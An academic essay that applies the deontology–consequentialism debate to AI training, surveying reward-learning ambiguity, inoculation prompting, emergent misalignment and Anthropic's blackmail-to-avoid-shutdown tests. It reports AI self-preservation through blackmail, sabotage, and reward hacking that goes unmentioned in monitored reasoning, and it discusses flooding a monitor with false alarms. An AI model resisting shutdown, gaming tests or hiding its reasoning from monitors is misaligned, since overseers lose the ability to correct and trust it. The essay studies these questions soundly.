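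The second step needs information that the first doesn't provide. From verdicts about cases with certain outcomes, we can learn at most how the outcomes rank, but expected value also depends on how far apart they are. Suppose we multiply every negative total in the original ranking by ten. The order stays the same, and so does every verdict about a case with a certain outcome. But killing an innocent skier to save five now scores minus 950 instead of minus 95. A 4 percent chance of that is worth minus 38, and a 96 percent chance of plus 5 is worth plus 4.8, so shooting has an expected value of minus 33.2 and the ranger must not shoot. Two consequentialists who rank every outcome in the same order and both maximize expected value can therefore still disagree about the skier. They need some reason to think that an innocent death is as bad as 100 others, not merely that it ranks below them.

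In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar argues that the central ideas of simple decision theory shouldn't put deontologists off, since it resembles consequentialist reasoning only superficially. But he criticizes Colyvan, Cox and Steele, who modeled deontology and virtue ethics in 2010, for not arguing that deontologists should adopt expected-utility theory. He adds that their models leave no room for acts beyond duty or for permission to do less than the best. Lazar thinks accommodating such permissions means changing the rule for choosing as well as the values assigned to outcomes. A rule that always requires the option with the highest expected value would require the ranger to ski down and warn the five people himself, at great risk to his own life, if that option scored highest.

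S. Andrew Schroeder has a more basic worry, that a model can keep a theory's verdicts but lose its reasons, and then raise questions that make no sense without those reasons. Colyvan, Cox and Steele ask how a deontologist would rank an act that is equally likely to satisfy an obligation or to be morally neutral. Schroeder replies that for some Kantians no such act exists. They judge an act by its *maxim*, the principle on which the agent acts, and the maxim either satisfies the obligation or doesn't, whatever happens afterwards. Deontologists may have neglected the question because it rests on a view of action that they reject. He thinks the model at best distracts them and at worst leaves them struggling to answer the question.

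Colyvan, Cox and Steele can reply that they never claimed to capture a deontologist's reasons. They claim that their models draw attention to questions deontologists tend to overlook, such as what to do when results are uncertain.

Schroeder is right that the question about ranking assumes too much, and a Kantian can refuse to answer it in that form. But the ranger still has to decide whether to shoot, and his maxim must mention his evidence, because he doesn't know whether the skier is a murderer. The Kantian has to say whether someone may act on the maxim of shooting people who are 96 percent likely to be murderers when this would save five lives. If she thinks he may, she also has to say whether he still may at 90 percent. Schroeder sees more promise in Lazar's use of the method than in most others, because it has a limited purpose and pays closer attention to what deontologists care about.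 Lazar has to attend to those concerns before he calculates, because he can't use the ranking to decide whether a 4 percent chance of killing an innocent man should count as a small harm or as a serious wrong.

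## What an AI system learns from verdicts and from the reasons given for them

When a theory gives the ranger no verdict about a skier who may be innocent, he can ask why killing is wrong and work from there. An AI system that has learned from examples may have only the verdicts. Suppose a bank trains a system to answer customers' questions, using sample replies that its staff have labelled acceptable or unacceptable. They accept every honest reply and reject every lie. At least three theories fit these samples:

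- **T** is a rule that forbids lying.
- **C1** is a ranking of outcomes that gives minus 10 to a lie the system itself tells now, and 0 to everything else.
- **C2** is a ranking that gives minus 10 for each person deceived, whoever deceives them.

In training, only the system can deceive anyone. A lie to a customer breaks T and scores −10 on both rankings, while an honest reply complies with T and scores 0 on both. The three theories therefore agree about every sample.

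Later, when the bank is using the system, a fraudster is about to deceive two customers. The system can stop him only by telling him, falsely, that the bank has frozen their accounts.

| Situation | Act | T | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Lie to a customer | Forbidden | −10 | −10 |
| Training | Answer honestly | Permitted | 0 | 0 |
| Fraud | Lie to the fraudster | Forbidden | −10 | −10 |
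| Fraud | Don't lie, and he deceives two customers | Permitted | 0 | −20 |

On T and C1, the system must not lie. On C2 it must, because one deceived person is better than two.

C1, T's consequentialist counterpart, is an agent-relative ranking. It ignores everyone else's lies and counts only the one the system would be telling now, so it never recommends one lie today to avoid two tomorrow. As long as the system has an honest option, such as saying nothing, T and C1 agree in every possible case. No sample of verdicts, however unusual, could therefore show which of the two the system had learned, though one question about the fraudster would show if it had learned C2 instead.

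So a system will behave the same whether it learns and keeps the whole of T or the whole of C1. But systems often learn only part of a theory. Suppose the samples never covered misleading truths, and a customer asks about fees. The system could truthfully reply that an account has no monthly fee, without mentioning the yearly one. A system that generalizes from T has to class the reply as a lie or as something else. A system that generalizes from C1 might give it an intermediate score, such as minus 4, which would rule the reply out in most cases but not when a lot was at stake.

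The theory may also change after training. Suppose the bank adds 3 points for making a sale, and no reply can make more than one sale. On C1, a lie that makes a sale scores minus 7, so the system still won't lie, and on T it may pursue sales only by honest means. Then an engineer who finds the system too strict about small inaccuracies cuts the penalty for lying from 10 to 2. The same lie now scores plus 1, so the C1 system starts lying to customers, whereas T has no penalty to cut. One small edit can therefore do more damage to one version than to the other. This doesn't show that T and C1 disagreed before the edit, because the engineer has replaced C1 with a different ranking.

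Finally, the wording of the theory may affect which lesson the system learns. C1 and C2 both explain honesty by how outcomes rank. If the bank's staff write that explanation beside every sample, the system might be more likely to learn C2 than if they had written "because that would be a lie". This is only a guess about how AI systems generalize, and it would need experimental testing.

### Reward functions that fit the same behaviour

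In reinforcement learning, a system learns to act so as to maximise a numerical reward. Since around 2000, researchers have also worked in reverse, observing how an expert acts and inferring what reward the expert is pursuing. They soon noticed that several different rewards usually fit the same behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much of this ambiguity remains even with unlimited data.

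In their model, an environment consists of states, actions, and the probability of reaching each state after each action. A reward function R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) assigns a number to each transition from state *s* to state *s′* by action *a*. The best way of acting has the highest expected total reward, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ.

Some pairs of reward functions recommend the same behaviour in every environment. The best-known way to make such a pair is *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999. It gives each state a number Φ(*s*), and changes the reward as follows:

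R₂(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = R₁(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

Suppose that γ is 0.9, and that the number for being on a call is 10 and for every other state is 0. The system now earns 9 extra points for starting a call and loses 10 if it hangs up one step later. Discounted for the delay, the loss is worth 9, so it cancels the gain. The new function contains a bonus and a penalty that the old one didn't, but the ranking of ways of acting stays the same. This is the closest parallel in reward learning to T and C1.

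The ambiguity between C1 and C2 is less harmless. None of the kinds of data that Skalse and colleagues analyse can determine the reward for a transition that is impossible in training. In the bank's training, no third party could deceive a customer, so the samples fit a reward for that event of 0 (as on C1), minus 10 (as on C2) or plus 1,000 equally well.

The problem extends beyond events that never happened in training. Suppose a vague reply misleads half the customers who receive it and informs the other half. The bank's intended reward is minus 10 for misleading a customer and 0 for informing one, so a vague reply is worth minus 5 on average. Saying nothing is worth 0, so an expert acting on the bank's wishes never gives vague replies. But a perverse reward function that gives plus 5 for misleading a customer and minus 15 for informing one also averages minus 5, so it fits the expert's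 behaviour just as well.

Now suppose the bank takes on customers who misread vague replies 90 percent of the time. By the bank's own standard, a vague reply is worth minus 9. By the perverse one it is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 15, or plus 3, so a system that had learned the perverse function would start giving vague replies. With a different pair of numbers, the new average could have been anything. Skalse and colleagues prove this in general for learning from an expert's choices. If the probabilities of an action's possible results differ between training and use, then for any value you choose, some reward function fits the training data perfectly and gives the action that value in use.

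Their proof requires rewards that depend on how an action turns out. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, a vague reply in a given state has the same reward whatever its outcome, so a penalty for informing people can't mask a bonus for misleading them in the expert's behaviour. We can write T and C1 in this simpler form because lying is wrong under both, however many people it misleads. This is an advantage of judging acts by their type, but C1 has it as much as T does, and it doesn't help with situations that never appeared in training.

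Developers often collect comparisons instead, by showing people two pieces of behaviour and asking which is better. If people never made mistakes, their answers would reveal only the order in which the behaviours rank, which is too little to settle risky cases like the ranger's. Surprisingly, mistakes can supply what is missing. On a standard model, the probability that someone picks the better of two behaviours is

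1 / (1 + *e*^(−β*d*))

where *d* is the difference in value between them and β measures how reliable the person is. When β is 1, people pick the better behaviour about 73 percent of the time if the difference is 1, and about 95 percent of the time if it is 3. A learner can therefore estimate the difference from how often people get it wrong. Skalse and colleagues warn that this result relies heavily on the exact form the mistakes take. It also seems least useful where moral theories most need it. A penalty of 100 for killing an innocent person and a penalty of 1,000 would both produce practically no mistakes, so in any realistic amount of data they would look the same as each other and as an absolute ban.

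More varied training can remove some of the ambiguity. Earlier work found that a learned reward can carry over to new environments if the expert's demonstrations come from environments that work in sufficiently different ways. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) builds on this with a method for choosing where to collect the next demonstration, since demonstrations are hard to collect. The method first cycles through the available environments to get a reliable estimate of the reward, then picks whichever environment will most reduce the remaining uncertainty. It needed significantly fewer demonstrations, and it has a proven upper bound on the data it requires that doesn't increase with the number of available environments.

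For the bank, this would mean training the system in some settings where other people can also deceive customers. If an expert refused to lie to a fraudster in one of those settings, that would rule out C2. No choice of settings would distinguish T from C1.

Skalse and colleagues observe that when the data leave a question open, the answer depends mostly on the learning algorithm's *inductive bias*, its tendency to generalize in some ways and not in others. We can show mathematically that C1 and C2 both fit the bank's samples, but we need experiments to find out which one a particular kind of system will learn.

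### The same replies with a different description attached

Most of these experiments use language models, which learn first from a very large amount of text and then from a smaller set of examples, in a step called *fine-tuning*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, examined what happens when two traits always occur together in the examples. They rewrote the answers to short maths questions in Spanish, all in capital letters, and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on them. When they gave the model ordinary requests on other subjects, it used both Spanish and capitals.

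Tan and colleagues repeated the training with the line "You always speak in Spanish" added before each example, leaving the questions and answers the same. When they tested the model without the line, it answered in English, though often still in capitals. When the added line was about capitals, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. They call this *inoculation prompting*, because asking for an unwanted trait during training protects the model from acquiring it.

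Their more worrying examples concern computer code. Jan Betley and colleagues had found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can also make it hostile to humans in conversations that have nothing to do with code, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. Tan and colleagues compared four lines that could go before the insecure code:

| Added line | Did it prevent the wider misalignment? |
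|---|---|
| The model is a malicious, evil assistant | Yes, almost completely |
| The model's code often has a subtle error, but it is otherwise helpful and honest | Yes |
| The model writes code and notices that users often ask for it | No |
| A meaningless string of characters | No |

The third line closely resembles the second but doesn't mention the errors, so the effect seems to depend on the line's meaning and not just its presence. Models trained with the first line still wrote insecure code when it was absent. They had learned the behaviour in the examples but had not generalised from it in the same way.

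Betley and colleagues had also tried a version in which the user asks for insecure code for educational purposes, and this reduced the wider misalignment. Tan and colleagues repeated their own analysis on models trained this way and concluded that the request works as a kind of inoculation. The request gives the insecure code an innocent explanation. Without it, the most likely explanation of an assistant that slips security holes into people's programs may be that the assistant is malicious.

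Even harmless answers can lead a model to this conclusion. When Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, it became more misaligned. The line about a malicious assistant reduced this effect too, even though the answers weren't malicious.

Tan and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes a model less when the model already expects the examples. A model that has just read that it always speaks Spanish expects a Spanish answer, so training on one does less to make it speak Spanish in general. To test this, they first taught a smaller model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. They then fine-tuned it on answers in capitalized Spanish. Adding "You are Bob" limited the spread of Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, which was only possible because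 the model had learned who Bob was. But "You are Alice" had a weaker effect than an explicit instruction to use capitals, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

Wichers and colleagues report a similar result in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They split 3,372 instructions into halves for training and testing, and trained a model on replies that were both playful and brief. When they asked for brevity during training, the model kept nearly all of the playfulness and almost none of the brevity.

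The method isn't very predictable. Anthropic reports that how strongly a line brings out a trait only roughly predicts how well it inoculates against that trait, so it may be hard to pick a good line in advance. Anthropic also reports that longer training sometimes weakens the effect. Tan and colleagues found that the hidden trait can return when a later instruction merely mentions the security of the model's code.

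These experiments are unusually clean because the replies are identical word for word and only the description changes. They show that two models can receive the same verdicts on the same acts and behave very differently afterwards. But "you are a malicious, evil assistant" describes the character behind the behaviour rather than a moral theory, and the contrast is closer to that between Hurley's gangster and the honest customer than to that between T and C1.

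### Refusals with and without a reason

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic came closer to varying moral reasons in *Teaching Claude Why*. They wanted to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in three fictional test scenarios. In one, a company is about to shut the model down, and the model could prevent this by threatening to reveal an engineer's affair. In the others, it could sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved an average of 22 percent of the time across the three scenarios.

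They first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faces a similar temptation and never gives in, but the rate fell only to 15 percent. They then generated new examples with an extra instruction to think carefully about ethics, and deleted the instruction before training. In these examples, the assistant still never gave in, but it was more likely to discuss its ethical obligations in the reply. With the best version of the instruction, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

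| Training examples | Approximate size (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Refusals | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users in ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

(A token is a word or part of a word.) In the last row's examples, a *user* faces the dilemma, perhaps because breaking a rule would help them reach a reasonable goal, and the assistant only gives advice. These examples therefore never show an assistant resisting temptation, yet the model did as well in the tests after training on them as it did after 28 times as much training on situations that closely resembled the tests.

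The quality of the advice mattered greatly. As a last step in preparing the examples, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of its *constitution*, Anthropic's document describing how it should behave. Without this step, the rate was 19 percent, barely better than with no training.

One could say the 15 percent model learned something like Sachs's list of commands, which covers only the acts on it. Kutasov and colleagues found a similar pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they had trained on scenarios resembling the tests. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. This comparison is weaker than the one in the table because the two models also differ in other ways.

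The experiment only partly supports the conclusion that reasons teach a model what verdicts can't, because the examples differed in more than their reasons. In one that Kutasov and colleagues print, the assistant with the ethical instruction also decides to document the situation, say openly that the criteria are flawed, and raise the matter through proper channels. These are further acts with their own verdicts, and the model might have learned from them what to do instead of cheating, which a bare refusal doesn't teach.

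The reasons in these examples also don't belong to any one moral theory. After training on the advice, the model declined to blackmail the engineer and explained why at length. It wrote that its goal didn't justify every means and that blackmail would violate the engineer's privacy, both of which a Kantian could have written. It also wrote that blackmail would set a bad precedent for AI systems, which is an argument about outcomes. Kutasov and colleagues compared thoughtful explanations with thin ones, but not deontological explanations with consequentialist ones.

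### Principles that come with explanations

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new version of Claude's constitution. It kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases, but replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways. For example, it explains that when Claude's aims conflict, Claude should generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

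The main argument for explaining principles is that no list of examples can cover every situation in which a model might misbehave. Kutasov and colleagues say that for this reason they want Claude to learn something that extends to situations it wasn't trained on. A reason can apply to cases that a rule's wording doesn't cover. A rule against disabling a monitoring program doesn't mention flooding the program with so many false alarms that its operators stop reading them, but the reason for the rule applies to both, since either way humans lose the ability to catch the model's mistakes.

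They tested whether a model can learn from such a document by training a base model on text that discusses the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described difficult conversations, but the blackmail rate still fell from 65 to 19 percent. Models that could recall more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less often, which is some evidence that they had not merely memorized it. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

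But explaining a principle to a model can also give it a reason to abandon the principle. A theological voluntarist who stops believing in God's goodness has to revise her view of what is right. Similarly, a model that respects human oversight because its values may be flawed would lose that reason if it became convinced that its values were excellent. A model that had learned only the rule would not depend on that reason. The explanation offers some protection, because a model with flawed values might easily be convinced that they were excellent, and so should distrust that conviction. Firm rules offer more protection but cover fewer cases. Combining explanations with firm rules makes sense if the concern is both unforeseen situations and clever arguments for making an exception.

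### When the written reason isn't what drives the act

All this assumes that when a model writes a good reason, that reason influences what the model does. A person can refuse a bribe out of fear and claim to have acted on principle. Likewise, a model can give an explanation that fits its behaviour but doesn't explain it, just as a ranking derived from a deontologist's verdicts matches those verdicts without explaining them.

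Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out what the model is doing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's models, describes a small training run that put pressure on this reasoning as well as on the answers. The run didn't contribute to any released model. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. They concern *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, such as altering a test so that faulty code passes it.

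During training, features of the answers that go with hacking became 26 percent more common, while words connected with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning. Someone who read only the reasoning might have thought that the problem was going away. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. If the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

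In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the pressure seems to be why it stopped mentioning them in the other run.

This doesn't discredit the Anthropic results, because Kutasov and colleagues measured whether the model blackmailed people, not whether it wrote admirable things, and training on better explanations changed what it did. Their experiment also differs from Google's, since they switched off the separate reasoning step and trained on explanations addressed to the user. But it doesn't follow that the model behaves well because of the reasons it now writes. The explanations in the training examples may have worked as the line about Spanish did, by changing what kind of assistant the model infers from the examples. A conscientious assistant would write conscientious explanations and decline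 to blackmail people, without either necessarily causing the other.

Kutasov and colleagues found one sign of such a gap. After training on the constitution, a model answered questions about what Claude thinks differently from questions about what it thinks itself. The difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. They take it to mean that the model has not fully adopted the character the documents describe.

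Changing the fact that a reason mentions tests the reason better than reading it does. If the bank's system writes that it won't lie because the customer would be misled, we can give it a customer who wants a made-up balance for a training exercise and knows the figure is false. If the system still refuses, it can't have been responding only to the prospect of the customer being misled. The same test separated the voluntarist from the utilitarian, and with an AI system we can actually run it thousands of times, holding every other detail constant.

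### What a direct comparison would involve

None of these experiments compares a deontological theory with its exact counterpart. A direct comparison could start by giving three copies of one model the same refusals to lie, word for word except for one sentence of explanation. For the first copy, the explanation would be that the requested reply would be a lie (T); for the second, that the outcome in which the assistant has lied ranks lowest for that assistant (C1); and for the third, that lies leave people deceived, which is bad whoever tells the lie (C2).

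Researchers could first test the copies on the case of the fraudster. If the third copy lied to him and the other two didn't, the models would have learned something from the explanations that they did not learn from the refusals alone. If the second copy lied as well, this would support the guess that talk of outcomes pushes a model from C1 towards C2. Researchers could then test misleading truths, which none of the examples cover, and finally tell each copy that its own lies matter less than it had supposed.

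Suppose the first two copies generalized differently. Portmore and the Kantian might take this as proof that their theories are rivals, but Dreier could reasonably disagree. A model might also generalize differently from recipes in Celsius and recipes in Fahrenheit, perhaps because it had read more American cookbooks, and nobody would conclude that there are two kinds of heat. Schroeder's example of the health measure illustrates the same point about people. The experiment would show which wording is safer to train on, but not whether the wordings express different theories.

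If the first two copies never gave different verdicts, even after their beliefs changed, this wouldn't settle the philosophical question either, because the model might just have ignored the explanations.

### Whether a deontological system would be safe

D'Alessandro (2024) argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that advanced AI systems governed by standard versions of deontology need not be especially safe. Developers might hope that a system that had fully learned a deontological theory would be safer than one that maximizes something, because deontology forbids many of the acts people fear most from AI, including deception, theft and killing, even when those acts would serve a good end. D'Alessandro acknowledges that this makes deontology look attractive, and adds that it is popular and comparatively easy to implement.

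He claims more generally that a system can be moral without being safe, and vice versa. Abe's promise suggests how a moral system could be unsafe. Suppose a system has promised a user to finish a task overnight, and its operators, who suspect a fault, try to switch it off. If it takes its promises as seriously as Abe does, it has a moral reason to resist being switched off. Now imagine a system that always lets its operators switch it off, even halfway through guiding a lost hiker down a mountain. It is safe in that its operators stay in control, but letting the hiker come to harm could well be wrong. D'Alessandro thinks that when morality and safety conflict, we should choose safety.

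The theories he examines include moderate ones, on which causing harm is worse than failing to provide an equal benefit, and contractualist ones, which require people's consent. T is much simpler than either, but it illustrates the problem. It forbids the bank's system to lie and permits everything else, so the system could empty every account, truthfully report what it had done, and still comply with T. A rule against theft would deal with that case but leave others. A constraint excludes some dangerous acts but gives the system no reason to avoid those it doesn't cover.

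If D'Alessandro is right, the exact consequentialist counterpart of an unsafe deontological theory is just as unsafe. The harm a system causes depends on what it does, and a system that had fully learned C1 would empty the same accounts as one that had fully learned T. Developers who want a safe system therefore have to choose the right verdicts before choosing between explanations of them. The explanation matters to safety only because no system learns every verdict from its training, and because the theory it learns may later change.
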